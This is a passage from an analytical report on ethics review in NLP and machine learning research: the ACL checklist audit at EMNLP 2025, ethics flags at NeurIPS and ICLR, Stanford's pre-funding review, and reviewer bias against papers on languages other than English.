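But the same document lists harmful applications among the issues that ethics reviewers may raise. In one of its model reviews, the reviewer objects to a system because people could use it to expose someone's sexual orientation, a risk that comes from using the system rather than building it. The chairs therefore have some discretion. In practice, reviewers can probably object to a particular system's unequal performance, but they cannot object to the choice to work on English.

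Research that involves a small language community may face more scrutiny. Alikhani and Prabhakaran say that work with linguistic minorities may call for a full review, to check that the researchers took adequate precautions. That makes sense after disputes like the one over Māori recordings, but it makes a team that records speakers of a minority language more likely to need an ethics review than a team that ignores them. The extra burden is usually small, since most papers need only one ethics reviewer, but it falls on research the field has too little of.

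### The audit of EMNLP 2025

A detailed audit of completed checklists covers EMNLP 2025, one of the ACL's main conferences. ACL Rolling Review announced in *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025) that it would publish the completed checklists of accepted papers, partly to encourage authors to think more carefully about their answers.

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the checklists of 3,214 papers, 1,809 from the main track and 1,405 from Findings, a second tier of accepted papers. The checklists contain 73,922 responses, or 23 per paper, one for each of the form's 18 questions and five parts. A language model helped extract the answers, and the extraction appears reliable, since a manual check of 71 papers found only three errors. However, several of the paper's conclusions are unreliable.

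For their main finding, Jinnath and Zhao examined 2,074 "no" answers in the main track that required a reason. They classify 44.9% of the reasons as inadequate, because 721 had ten words or fewer and 213 were empty. Only the empty ones, about 10% of the main-track total, clearly broke the rules. In Findings, 44.6% of the reasons were classified as inadequate.

The paper also states that 53% of authors dismissed the potential risks of their work. But only 223 main-track papers, or 12%, were marked "no" on A2, so the 53% must include about 740 papers marked "not applicable". Some of these authors may have wanted to avoid the question, while others may have decided that a study of grammar or a faster training method posed no particular risk. The form did not ask for a reason with "not applicable", so there is no way to tell these cases apart from the data. Among the papers marked "no", 17.1%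 left the reason blank, which is about 38 papers, or 2% of the main track.

The same problem affects the questions about annotators. Jinnath and Zhao measure compliance by the share of "yes" answers and find it more than 3.5 times lower for these questions than for the rest of the form. Authors who used no annotators cannot truthfully answer "yes", so this comparison does not show that authors neglect the people who label their data. It would be more useful to know how many papers that used annotators have a "yes" for D5.

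Some authors contradicted themselves on the checklist, for example by saying that their paper used no datasets, models or other artifacts, then answering "yes" when asked whether it documented them. The abstract puts the share of such checklists at 6%, but the analysis finds at least one contradiction in 281 of the 1,809 main-track papers (15.5%) and in 18.1% of Findings papers. The 6% figure matches none of the detailed results, so 15.5% is the better one to use.

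Jinnath and Zhao blame carelessness, but the form's design probably also contributed. ACL Rolling Review admits that the old version was "unnecessarily long and error-prone", because authors could not skip sections that did not apply to them. Contradictory answers are also weak evidence of bad research, since someone who ticked the wrong box at the top of a section may have answered every question below it correctly.

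The audit provides the least information about the "yes" answers, which made up 57.8% of main-track responses. Authors often cited the same section for several questions, with a median of 2.25 references per section. Jinnath and Zhao see this as a lazy habit, but a good section on a dataset can properly answer most of the questions about data. They also found papers whose authors answered "yes" to A2 but cited a section that discussed only technical limitations. This would be a more serious failure than giving a short reason for "no", but they did not measure how common it was.

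The figures do not show how many authors discussed inequality, because A2 also covers privacy, security, surveillance and environmental damage. They also cannot show whether publishing the checklists made authors more careful, because the audit covers only one conference, without comparing it to an earlier one.

### Word counts and the proposed fixes

Word count is a poor measure of whether a reason is good, as Jinnath and Zhao partly acknowledge. Their example of a proper explanation, "The artifacts are used with their original license", has eight words and would fail their own test. Their example of an adequate reason has 16 words and says that the paper's authors neither use nor release datasets or models. This seems to contradict the rest of that paper's checklist, because the audit counted only reasons from authors who had said that they did use or create artifacts.

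The abstract nevertheless recommends a minimum word count. Authors could easily meet it by padding their answers or having a language model pad them. Galarnyk and colleagues had already built a tool that helps authors answer the checklist from the text of their paper, and 12 of its 13 test users found it useful and easy to use. Such a tool may help authors find the right section, but it also makes the length of an answer even weaker evidence that they thought about the question.

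The recommendations in the paper's discussion are better. One is to disable questions that do not apply, and ACL Rolling Review introduced a form in October 2026 that lets authors skip them. This should prevent most contradictions, although an author can now avoid all five questions about annotators with one false "no". Another is to forbid empty reasons, which software could easily enforce. Jinnath and Zhao also want reviewers to look harder at A2 when a paper does not discuss risks. Only this fix would test the substance of an answer, but it takes time from reviewers, who are already in short supply.

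None of these changes would require authors who answer "not applicable" to A2 to explain why. Asking them for one sentence would have affected about 740 main-track papers at EMNLP 2025, compared with about 38 for an outright ban on empty reasons. Many of the sentences would be formulaic, but reviewers could at least challenge false ones.

For B5, the form could replace the "yes" or "no" with a space for the languages and dialects that the authors tested. Authors could fill it in within seconds, and nobody would have to read hundreds of papers to find out which languages researchers study. Most authors would probably write "English", which is all that Bender's rule requires, so this space should not have a minimum word count.

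## Ethics review at machine learning conferences and before funding at Stanford

ACL reviewers see a paper only after its authors have chosen a topic, collected data and run experiments. The same is true at NeurIPS and ICLR (the International Conference on Learning Representations), two large machine learning conferences that also publish research on language models. Reviewers at both can flag ethical problems, and several studies have examined the results. Stanford University has tried having a panel discuss a project's risks before the researchers receive funding.

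### The NeurIPS impact statement of 2020

In 2020 NeurIPS began to require a section in every paper on the work's "ethical aspects and future societal consequences", good and bad. The section did not count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it did not apply to them. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the official instructions were confusing. According to one page, NeurIPS would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, but according to another, it might reject a paper for ethical reasons.

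Reviewers could also flag papers. *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues, 2021) reports that the organisers sent 13 papers to ethics advisers, rejected four, and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove problematic datasets. According to the computer science blog Computational Complexity (2021), the original reviewers and several levels of chairs also took part in the assessment. NeurIPS received more than 9,400 papers that year, so about one in 700 went to the advisers. The advisers saw only papers with strong technical reviews, so a weaker paper could be submitted elsewhere without their advice, however serious the ethical concern.

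Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 accepted papers. The statements averaged 169 words. Researchers effectively opted out in about 10% of papers, with rates ranging from 25% in theory to 1% in work on the social aspects of machine learning. Statements in the 35 NLP papers averaged 340 words, but OpenAI's GPT-3 paper raised that average with 4,337 words on misuse, fairness, energy use and other matters. Without it, the NLP average was 223 words, still a third more than in computer vision.

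Ashurst and colleagues cite a survey of 50 researchers in which the great majority had spent less than two hours on their statement, and just under half had spent less than one.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and found that 24% mentioned bias or fairness, while 30% mentioned efficiency. Some statements were specific and useful, such as one group's warning that its method for predicting health from genes would work best for people of European ancestry, because most of the underlying studies had been done on them. Other authors wrote that their work had no negative effects, or used "bias" without saying whether they meant unfairness to people or a statistical error. Blodgett and colleagues had found similar confusion in NLP papers.

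Authors are also more likely to notice a harm if they know the people it affects. Two thirds of the accepted papers had an author at a North American institution, but only three of the 1,898 had one in Africa. Authors required to imagine who might be left out will probably overlook many Hausa and Yoruba speakers if hardly anyone writing the statements works near them.

These studies cover only what authors wrote, so they cannot show whether writing it changed any research. The sample also leaves out rejected papers, including the four that the organisers turned down on ethical grounds.

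### The change to a checklist in 2021

NeurIPS replaced the compulsory section with a checklist after one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explain that authors had asked for more guidance and more freedom in where to discuss these matters. The organisers put the checklist in the paper template, hoping authors would see the questions early. Answering "no" was acceptable, and the organisers told reviewers to reward authors for admitting limitations.

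After the change, any discussion of harm had to fit within the page limit. NeurIPS raised the limit from eight pages to nine, but Ashurst and colleagues note that authors could use the extra page for anything. The change also made it harder to study what authors say about harm, because they no longer had to say it in a single labeled section.

The separate ethics review continued, and from 2021 it covered every flagged paper, not only those likely to be accepted. *A Retrospective on the NeurIPS 2021 Ethics Review Process* (Bengio, Raji and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviewers flagged 265 of 9,122 submissions. The organisers accepted eight papers conditionally and rejected one because its authors could not realistically make the necessary changes in time. Ethics reviewers sometimes recommended new experiments or a different dataset, but more often they asked authors to discuss a problem.

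Reviewers rarely agreed on which papers to flag. As an experiment, NeurIPS gave 882 papers to two separate committees. One committee flagged 23 papers and the other 22, but only three papers were on both lists. Random flagging would have produced an average overlap of about 0.6 papers, so the flags were not completely random. Still, if one committee flagged a paper, the chance that the other did too was about 13%.

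The ethics reviewers also disagreed with each other. Of the papers that two of them examined, both found no ethical issue in about 35%, and only one found an issue in another 26%. Some of the mistaken flags came from reviewers who disliked a paper or thought its results were badly presented.

To find papers that reviewers had missed, the chairs searched the submissions for terms related to surveillance, artificial faces and voices, and datasets that their creators had withdrawn. This kind of search can find a paper that uses a suspect dataset, but it is much less useful for finding one that tests only English, because researchers who test only English often do not name the language.

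### Flags for bias and fairness

NeurIPS has published the number of main-track papers that reviewers flagged for discrimination, bias or fairness. The 2021 figures come from Bengio and colleagues, and the 2022 and 2023 figures come from NeurIPS (2023).

| Year | Submissions | Flagged for any reason | Flagged for discrimination, bias or fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9,122 | 265 | 34 |
| 2022 | 10,411 | 362 | 47 |
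| 2023 | 12,345 | 395 | 122 |

Part of the jump in 2023 comes from a change to the form, which for the first time required reviewers to name at least one area of concern. In 2022, they flagged 80 papers without naming any and ticked "I don't know" for 38. Without those papers, fairness accounted for at most 19% of the flagged papers in 2022, compared with 31% in 2023. Concern about fairness therefore probably grew, unless the new form also led reviewers to tick more boxes.

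The 2022 total is uncertain. *Reflections on the NeurIPS 2022 Ethics Review Process* (Luccioni, Raji and colleagues, 2022) puts it at 419 papers and reports that reviewers gave no category for 115 of them. The ethics chairs read all 115 and found no apparent ethical issue in 103.

The counts do not show what happened to the papers flagged for fairness, or how many of them concerned languages or dialects. They also combine different problems, since a face recogniser that works badly for Black women and a language model trained on stereotypes would both appear in the last column.

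The checklist is still compulsory, and authors still do not need a separate section on impact. Under the code of ethics in the current NeurIPS (2026) handbook, authors should look for bias against people of a certain "gender, race, sexuality, or other protected characteristics" and report how well a dataset represents the population it is meant for. The code does not mention languages or dialects, although a medical chatbot that fails in Hausa could fall under its warning about technology that excludes people from services such as healthcare. Ethics reviewers can only advise. In its call for volunteers, NeurIPS (2026) describes their work as neither disciplinary nor punitive, and reserves rejection for rare and gross violations.

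### What authors changed after a flag at ICLR

A rejected paper usually goes to another conference, where the new reviewers may not know about earlier objections. Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026), in *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, investigated what authors do between rejection and resubmission. They used ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, while NeurIPS publishes rejected papers only if the authors agree.

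The group collected 47,893 submissions from 2021 to 2026 and found 2,498 with an ethics flag. The number flagged each year rose from 107 in 2022 to 1,100 in 2026. Of the flagged papers, 1,857 had been rejected or withdrawn. The researchers searched for later public versions of these, allowing for changes of title and coauthors, and checked the best 601 matches by hand. They kept 446, about a quarter of the rejected and withdrawn papers. For each one, they found the ethical concern in the original review and compared the relevant parts of the submitted and public versions.

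| What changed in response to the concern | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing visible | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly the wording, such as a longer discussion of harms | 153 | 34% |
| Both procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures, such as consent or access to data | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods, such as data or tests | 5 | 1% |

Only 76 papers, or 17%, had a relevant change in how the authors did the research or released its results. For example, some authors removed personal identifiers, and others added safety tests or obtained approval from an institutional review board.

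Nishi and colleagues conclude that flags mostly change how authors present their research. The figures are consistent with that conclusion, but they do not show that 83% of authors ignored a valid objection. Many flags at NeurIPS were mistaken, and a mistaken flag gives authors no reason to change their methods. Other authors may already have done what the reviewer wanted, as in six of the 25 cases the researchers read closely. And if the reviewer complained that the paper did not discuss a risk, adding a paragraph may have been enough.

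The 17% could also be too high, because authors revise rejected papers anyway. A team might add a new test for scientific reasons and happen to address the ethical concern. The study has no comparison group of unflagged papers, so it cannot show how often this happened.

The study also misses any harmful project that authors abandoned because of a flag, since there was no later version to find. It leaves out the roughly 640 flagged papers that were not rejected or withdrawn, whose authors may have made changes to get them accepted.

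To learn about motives, Nishi and colleagues read the full review history of 25 papers and invited their authors to an interview. Authors often made partial concessions in their replies to reviewers, then left them out of the next version of the paper. This makes sense if they mainly wanted higher scores. Usually only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the ethical concern, and the NeurIPS experiment suggests that reviewers at the next conference would probably not raise it again.

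Only three of the 25 authors agreed to talk. One said peer reviews were "mostly to filter out papers", and another compared review to a coin flip. The third called it an editorial process, but had also recruited 5,000 participants for another round of data labeling. These interviews help explain how authors may think, but three people cannot represent everyone who wrote the 446 papers.

Nishi and colleagues report only combined outcomes for ICLR's six categories of ethics flag, so the study gives no separate results for fairness. Nine of the 25 papers they read closely raised concerns about fairness or discrimination, but they chose the 25 to cover a range of outcomes, so counting the changes among those nine would not give a reliable rate. Authors may change their work more often in response to fairness flags, since testing a system on another group can be easier than replacing a dataset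 collected without consent, or less often, since adding a sentence about "potential bias" is easier than either.

Nishi and colleagues recommend that authors confidentially disclose earlier ethics flags when they resubmit. An independent ethics reviewer would then assess the concern without telling the ordinary reviewers about it. This would make it harder for authors to drop a concession, and would add little burden if the flag was sound. If the flag was mistaken, the authors would have to answer it again at every conference, so the first conference should be able to cancel it.

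They also suggest an ethics review before authors may submit a full paper. This would catch problems while they are still easy to fix, but conferences would have to read plans from thousands of teams, many of which would never finish their papers. A funder considers far fewer projects and already reads their plans.

### How Stanford reviews a project before funding

Stanford's Ethics and Society Review began in 2020 as a condition for grants from the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI. Bernstein, Rajala and colleagues (2021) describe its first year in *ESR*. They designed and ran the review because, under US rules, institutional review boards should not consider the long-range effects of applying research findings.

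The process has five steps.

1. Researchers submit a statement with their grant application, usually of one page or a little more. They describe risks to society as a whole, to groups within it, and to other parts of the world. They then explain what they will do about each risk in the design of the project.
2. The institute judges the scientific merit of all applications and forwards only the ones it would like to fund.
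3. At least two professors read each proposal, one from a related field and one from a different one. They rate their concern from 1 to 5 and write comments. The whole panel then discusses the most worrying proposals.
4. All the researchers receive the comments. Some can go ahead, while others must reply in writing or meet the panel's chairs, and this can continue for several rounds.
5. The panel sends its recommendation to the institute, which makes the final decision. The institute does not release the money until the review is complete.

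The requirement to explain a remedy was added because researchers had at first named a risk and then argued that it was unlikely, which did nothing to reduce it.

One large project proposed AI tutors for schools and online courses. The panel warned that a tutor trained to keep students engaged might concentrate on those most likely to stay and neglect those most likely to drop out, who are often poor. This resembles the feedback loop that Hashimoto and colleagues described, but the panel raised the problem before anyone had built the system. The researchers put a specialist in inclusive education in charge of making the data represent different kinds of students, promised to test the tutors on diverse groups, and agreed to consult experts on educational equality throughout the project.

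In another project, researchers planned to analyse satellite images. They recognised that their models might perform differently in different parts of the world, and promised to test them globally with a particular focus on Africa. An NLP team might similarly promise to test a speech recogniser on AAE or a chatbot in Yoruba. For the hypothetical hate-speech detector trained on English tweets, a panel could ask the team, before any tweets were labelled, to hire annotators who speak AAE. A conference reviewer sees the work after it is done, and can usually ask only for a paragraph acknowledging that the team had no such annotators.

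Some promises were weaker. Medical and engineering researchers who wanted to measure stress at work had to answer concerns that employers could use the technology to watch their staff. The panel eventually accepted their promise to explain the system's privacy protections in every paper. That may influence other researchers, but it would not stop an employer from removing the protections.

### Results of the first year

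The panel reviewed 41 proposals in its first year and eventually supported all of them. It asked for a response on all six large grants and on ten of the 35 smaller ones, three of which went through more than one round.

In 26 of the 35 smaller proposals, the panel raised an issue that the researchers had not mentioned. It brought up harm to particular groups in 11 of them, while the researchers had done so in seven. Researchers mentioned unrepresentative data or participants more often, in 18 statements. This suggests that they already knew to ask who was in a dataset but thought less about who would be harmed if the finished system went wrong.

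Bernstein and colleagues then surveyed the lead researchers on the smaller grants and received answers from 23 of the 35 projects. Of those who answered, 58% said the review had influenced the design of their project. All were willing to go through it again, though 37% of those whose proposals had passed without further discussion would do so only if required.

Interviews with 16 researchers suggested a more modest effect. Four named a concrete change they had made, and two of those changes were significant. One engineer's team was considering making privacy its main research question. Six others were at an early stage and expected the review to influence them later. Five reported no change. One could not act on the panel's advice because the data had already been collected, which shows that a project may be well under way before its researchers apply for funding.

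All these results are self-reported. Nobody measured the researchers' plans before the review or compared the researchers with similar ones who had not gone through it, and a few had applied partly because they liked the idea of an ethics review. People outside the panel and the funding programme conducted the interviews, which should have made it easier for researchers to be critical. But the survey left out the six large grants, where the panel had asked for the most.

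More importantly, the published results cover only what researchers intended, and a changed plan does not guarantee a better outcome. To find out whether the review reduced inequality, someone would have to check whether the AI tutors helped students at risk of dropping out, or whether the satellite models worked in Africa. Bernstein and colleagues planned to ask for brief annual updates, which could show whether researchers had kept their promises.

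A review is not useful just because it happens early. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British experiment in which nanoscience researchers had to list environmental, social and ethical risks when they applied for a grant. Very few considered the environment, and none considered future effects on society. Most wrote about smaller matters such as laboratory safety, and in interviews they said they lacked guidance and felt "out of their depth". Those who did better had brought in specialists from other fields. The Stanford panel offers that kind of help, which is probably as important as its control over funding.

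### Later use and limits

The review has grown since its first year. Stanford HAI (2024), the institute that first adopted it, reported that the review had covered more than 160 proposals from over 250 researchers, worth more than $67 million. Stanford University (2023) stated that several major technology companies were using it as a model and other parts of the university were exploring it. The Stanford Daily reported that the board has also received requests to review projects outside the formal grant process. These accounts come from Stanford and show interest in the method, but contain no later evidence on whether it works.

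A larger version would need more staff. The panel's members are professors with other work to do, and Bernstein and colleagues estimate that a first check by staff or junior researchers could halve the number of proposals the professors have to read. The panel's 160 proposals over about five years are few compared with the thousands of papers that NeurIPS receives in a single year. A national funder would have to train many reviewers, who might disagree as often as those at NeurIPS. Bernstein and colleagues had some evidence that different panel members would feel similar levels of concern about the same proposal, but they had not tested whether members would raise the same issues.

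The panel had no representatives of the communities the research might affect, which Bernstein and colleagues call an obvious limitation. Professors of medicine or sociology may foresee that a speech recogniser will fail for some Māori speakers, but they are less likely to know which errors those speakers would tolerate. Te Hiku Media's language specialists knew this and blocked a version of the recogniser despite its better average score.

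The review also has little effect on which topics receive money, because the panel sees only proposals that the institute has already chosen on merit. The panel can ask the team behind an English chatbot to test other languages, but it cannot fund a Yoruba project that nobody proposed or that the institute ranked too low. To redirect money towards neglected languages, the institute would have to change how it selects proposals.

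The Stanford review also does not cover research without a grant. Stanford CASBS, a research centre at the university that helps run the review, argues that making review a condition of funding brings in people who would never volunteer for an ethics discussion. That is true of those who apply, but a company that pays for its own research can ignore the panel.

Researchers disagreed about how much power the panel should have. Eleven of the 16 interviewees thought it should be able to reject an especially harmful proposal, though five of them wanted it to rely mainly on discussion. Some engineers feared it would start to weigh social benefit against scientific merit, or prevent research on a dangerous technology that others would develop anyway. One panel member had wanted to veto several projects.

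### Who controls the conditions

In response to worries about academic freedom, Bernstein and colleagues say that researchers can still get money elsewhere. That is a fair answer for one institute at a wealthy university, but it would be less convincing if most funders adopted the same condition or the government imposed it on all its grants.

Who sets the condition also matters, because a funder can use the same power against research on inequality. If panels had to reject "divisive" projects, one might object to a speech recogniser that works badly for Black speakers, while another might object to the study that measured the difference. Koenecke and colleagues had to sort speakers by race to find that gap. A funder that refused to support research on race would have made the gap harder to detect and would not have improved the recognisers.

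US science funding officials already have room for this kind of judgement. Prunkl and colleagues note that the National Science Foundation, a major public funder, assesses applications for scientific merit and "broader impacts", which include "societally relevant outcomes". A study of AAE fits that description if officials regard unequal service as a problem for society, but they could use the same criterion to turn the study down if they regard it as political. "Keep Politics Out of Science Funding", an essay in The Hastings Center's *Science and Society*, urges bioethicists and others to comment on a proposal by the White House's budget office to revise the rules for government grants.

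A broad funding condition, such as a requirement that research benefit society, gives officials far more discretion than a narrow one. If a funder instead asks a team to state which groups are missing from its data and how it will test for errors, officials can check the answer without deciding whether they approve of the topic. Bernstein and colleagues recommend that a panel publish the principles it uses. This would at least let applicants see when the panel departs from them, but it would not protect applicants from a funder that openly changed its principles.

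## How reviewers treat papers on languages other than English

Peer reviewers already influence which languages researchers study. If a reviewer gives a paper on Bengali a low score because the language seems too narrow a subject, the paper's authors may choose English next time. *Are Non-English Papers Reviewed Fairly?* (Barkhordar, Safa and colleagues, 2026) measured how often reviewers judge a paper by its language instead of its merit. The researchers analysed 15,645 reviews of 7,906 papers, from six sets of NLP conference reviews dated 2023 to 2025. About 78% of the papers studied only English, and 4% studied one other language.

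### Fair and unfair versions of the same request

Suppose a paper presents a program that splits Korean words into stems and endings, and a reviewer lists the lack of a test on Japanese as a weakness. The criticism is unfair if the paper claims only that the program works for Korean, because no result in Japanese could disprove that claim. It is fair if the paper claims that the method works for any language that builds words this way, because a test on Korean alone is too little evidence.

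Barkhordar and colleagues compared each reviewer comment with the claims of the paper under review. They counted a comment as unfairly negative if it devalued the work because of its language, or treated another language (usually English) as a standard the paper had to meet. They counted it as unfairly positive if it praised the choice of language without considering how the paper used it. For example, one reviewer wrote, "More work in low-resource languages is always good."

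At least three NLP researchers with access to the full paper labeled each of 529 comments. They judged 73 comments unfairly negative, 17 unfairly positive and 439 neither. These numbers do not measure how common bias is, because language models had first picked out comments that looked suspicious or were hard to judge. The labelers disagreed about 89 comments. One difficult case involved a paper that proposed a "general method" but tested it on a single language.

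The unfairly negative comments fell into four types.

| Type of comment | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Demands more languages than the paper claims to cover | 62% | A method for Chinese should also have been tested on other languages written without spaces. |
| Dismisses the impact of the work | 16% | A study of Ancient Greek is too narrow. |
| Asks the authors to justify their choice of language | 12% | Why study only Sanskrit, when German also forms long compounds? |
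| Treats English as the standard | 9% | The authors should add English annotations, because English is more widely applicable. |

### How often reviewers make such comments

The researchers then tested six language models as bias detectors and ran the best one, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, on all the reviews. The table separates Chinese from the other languages because it accounts for about half of the papers on a single language other than English.

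| Papers on | Reviews | With unfair criticism | With unfair praise |
|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 12,125 | 43 (0.4%) | 2 (0.02%) |
| Chinese only | 352 | 31 (8.8%) | 6 (1.7%) |
| One other language | 324 | 40 (12.3%) | 25 (7.7%) |
| Several named languages | 1,913 | 51 (2.7%) | 31 (1.6%) |
| Several languages, not named | 595 | 1 (0.2%) | 1 (0.2%) |

Barkhordar and colleagues report bias in 14.8% of reviews of papers on a single non-English language and 0.37% of reviews of English-only papers, a ratio of about 40. These figures include both criticism and praise. Unfair criticism alone appeared in 10.5% of the first group of reviews and 0.35% of the second, a ratio of about 30.

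Most reviews of non-English papers therefore contained no unfair criticism, but a paper normally gets three reviews. If each review independently has a 10.5% chance of containing unfair criticism, about 28% of these papers will receive at least one such review. For English-only papers, the figure is about 1%.

### Weaknesses of the measure

The ratios depend heavily on how the researchers defined bias. They instructed the detector to treat a request for more languages as fair if the paper claimed to be general "or does not clearly limit its scope". Authors who study only English often do not mention the language, let alone limit their claims to it, so the same request will usually count as fair for a paper on English but biased for one on Korean. The rule is sensible, but it means the study does not show that reviewers ask for more languages 30 or 40 times as often when a paper is on a language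 other than English. Reviewers also cannot demand English results from an English-only paper. The 10.5% is more informative than either ratio.

The detector's errors probably do not explain the gap. It disagreed with the human labels on 34 of the 529 comments, and it missed bias more often than it wrongly flagged it. Errors could account for the whole gap only if the detector had wrongly flagged about one in seven reviews of non-English papers. Its result for English papers is less certain, because wrongly flagging one in every 300 reviews would account for about 40 of the 45 it flagged.

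A bigger concern is that the detector seems to make little use of a paper's claims. Given a paper's title, abstract and review, it scored 87.4, where 100 means perfect agreement with the human labels. When the researchers replaced the title and abstract with those of a random paper, the score fell only to 83.2. They reply that reviews often reveal what a paper was meant to do. That is plausible, but the detector may still misjudge a comment whose fairness depends on a claim the reviewer did not mention.

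Unfair criticism was also more common in reviews of papers that introduced datasets or benchmarks (2.2%) than in reviews of papers that introduced new models (0.7%). Papers on languages other than English may introduce datasets more often, but the gap between 2.2% and 0.7% is far too small to explain their 10.5% rate.

The study counts comments and does not compare scores or acceptance rates, so it cannot show how many papers reviewers rejected because of the language studied. Most public reviews are of accepted papers. If unfair comments lead to rejection, the true rate of such comments is higher than the study found, but many papers evidently received one and were accepted anyway.

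### What the guidelines say and whether they help

The ACL's *Reviewing Advice* for its 2021 conference listed a paper's focus on a language other than English among the reasons that often do not justify rejection. The organisers of the ACL's 2023 conference acknowledged that reviewers might judge the same approach differently depending on whether the authors had tested it on English.

ACL Rolling Review now gives reviewers a list of common but doubtful objections. One is that an approach tested only on a language other than English may not generalise. The guidelines say that the same is true of research tested only on English, and that work on any single language can be valuable in practice and in theory. They also warn against calling a topic "too niche", and tell reviewers to treat extra experiments as suggestions unless the paper's claims depend on them. But they do ask reviewers to object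 when a paper claims more than its tests support, so a reviewer may still ask for tests on Japanese if a paper tested only on Korean makes claims that depend on them.

Since October 2024, authors have been able to report a review that breaks these guidelines. The area chair, who oversees a paper's reviews and writes a summary recommendation, decides whether the complaint has merit. Under ACL Rolling Review's *ARR Area Chair Guidelines*, chairs should also check reviews for some of the listed objections, but they need only do a "surface check". A chair can easily spot a rude review this way, but has to read what the paper claims to decide whether a reviewer's request to include Japanese is fair.

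Review-checking software has so far not addressed this problem. ACL Rolling Review's *Using the REVAS review assistant tool in the ARR-May cycle* (2026) describes an optional tool that comments on draft reviews. It checks for 10 of the 17 listed objections, including "too niche" and requests for extra experiments, but not the one about languages other than English. It also has no access to the paper, so it could not compare a reviewer's request with the paper's claims. Such feedback can improve reviews in general. *LazyReview* (2025) describes an experiment in which reviews that people revised after feedback on such objections were more comprehensive and easier for authors to act on.

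The guidelines have not ended bias about languages, and it isn't clear whether they have reduced it. Barkhordar and colleagues found slightly less unfair criticism in the later reviews, but the data cover only three years and the mix of conferences changed. The data also include no reviews from before the ACL published its 2021 advice to compare with the later ones.

Choosing reviewers who know the language may help more. In its summary of 2023 peer review, the ACL reports that matching papers on non-English languages with reviewers who know those languages lowered the likelihood of an author complaint by a factor of 1.29, or just over a fifth. This figure covers every kind of complaint, so part of the drop may come from reviewers being better informed rather than less biased. Such reviewers are also hard to find. ACL Rolling Review received about 17,000 submissions in May 2026, and submissions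 are growing far faster than the number of reviewers.

### Citations and careers

Researchers also choose topics with citations in mind, because citations affect hiring and funding. Blasi and colleagues found that the number of languages in a paper did not predict how often other researchers cited it, regardless of venue, year or subfield. This suggests that researchers who do the extra work of testing more languages do not get more citations for it.

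Søgaard, who proposes a one-year ban on papers on English, cites this research as evidence that papers on other languages are cited less often. But the research looked at how many languages a paper covers, which can't show this, because a paper on Korean and a paper on English both cover one. Blasi and colleagues also found that the size of the economy of a language's speakers predicted the number of papers about that language better than the number of speakers did.

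The evidence is better for a gap based on where authors work. *Geographic Citation Gaps in NLP Research* (Rungta, Singh and colleagues, 2022) examined about 70,000 papers in the ACL Anthology. Authors in North America and Western Europe published 65% of them, and authors in Africa, South America and South-East Asia together published 3.7%. Citation counts differed by country even among papers on the same topic. For papers on sentiment analysis, which identifies the opinions expressed in a text, the median was seven citations for those from the United States and four for those from China.

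That comparison does not adjust for the year of publication, so the Chinese papers may have had less time to collect citations. It also does not show which languages the authors studied, and many researchers in China work on English. The study is evidence of unequal recognition between countries. This inequality probably affects research on smaller languages, because local researchers are the most likely to study them.

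Much of that research never reaches the conferences in these studies. *Towards the Roof of the World* (2026) found 140 papers on Tibetan. Only 37 were in the ACL Anthology, although 17 of those had appeared since 2024. *Some Languages are More Equal than Others* (2022) reports that research on Sinhala, a language of Sri Lanka, appears mostly at regional engineering conferences, and research on Sindhi, spoken in Pakistan and India, mostly in regional journals. Unfair reviews may have driven some of these authors away, but others may have preferred a journal that their colleagues read or a conference they could afford to attend.

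Tint searched the ACL Anthology for 15 research topics and recorded the gender and location of the 50 highest-ranked authors for each. Women made up 34% of the authors for "fairness", "bias" and "ethics", but 18% for the other topics, such as machine translation and speech recognition. North American institutions employed 48% of the authors for the first three topics and 40% of the others, while Asian institutions employed 10% and 27%. Only two of the 750 authors worked in Africa.

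A search engine's ranking is a rough way to choose leading researchers, and Tint did not record who studied which language. But the concentration of women in fairness research may affect their careers. *Internal and External Impacts of Natural Language Processing Papers* (2025) reports that work on ethics, bias and fairness gets significant attention in policy documents but far fewer academic citations.

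The lack of African researchers in other areas may also affect reviews. Kann, Dudy and McCarthy (2022) argue in *A Major Obstacle for NLP Research* that reviewers prefer papers that resemble their own, though they offer this as an opinion and did not measure it. If they are right, a paper on Hausa will often go to people who have never worked on a language like it.

### What a rule about languages could do

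A conference that required every paper to include tests in, say, five languages would turn the most common type of unfair reviewer comment into official policy, and the rule would be hardest to meet for teams working on small languages. A team working on English could often use existing translations of an English benchmark, while a team that had spent two years collecting Tibetan speech would have to find comparable recordings in four more languages or publish elsewhere.

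A fairer rule would require more languages only when a paper's claims depend on them. A paper on Tibetan speech would need only Tibetan. Authors who tested a method on English and called it a general advance would have to add languages or limit the claim to English. Most would probably limit the claim, so this rule, like Bender's, would make papers more accurate but produce little new software. ACL Rolling Review could enforce it by asking any reviewer who demands another language which claim is unsupported without it.

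Giving papers extra credit for studying a neglected language would give authors another reason to exaggerate their claims about helping its speakers. Reviewers already gave unfair praise in 4.6% of reviews of papers on a single non-English language.

Some credit for choosing a neglected language is fair. When a paper introduces a good first dataset for a language, ACL Rolling Review lets reviewers count the dataset's potential impact on the people it is meant for. A reviewer who gives that credit should explain what the dataset makes possible and check that its quality is good enough.

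## The proposal to ban research on English for a year

Reviewers sometimes ask authors to justify studying Sanskrit or Korean, but they rarely ask why a paper studies English. Søgaard, who works in computer science and philosophy at the University of Copenhagen, would instead discourage research on English. His 2022 paper simulating widening gaps between user groups also suggests that the ACL could limit papers on English, charge for them, or refuse to publish any for a year.

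### How much research covers only English

Søgaard estimates that about two thirds of NLP research at leading conferences is exclusively on English. This is a rough average of earlier counts, which ranged from 50% to 90%. He sees no improvement over the previous ten years. For one of those counts, *Square One Bias in NLP* (Ruder, Vulić and Søgaard, 2022) classified recent papers by hand and found that the typical experiment trains a standard model on labeled English data and aims only for accuracy.

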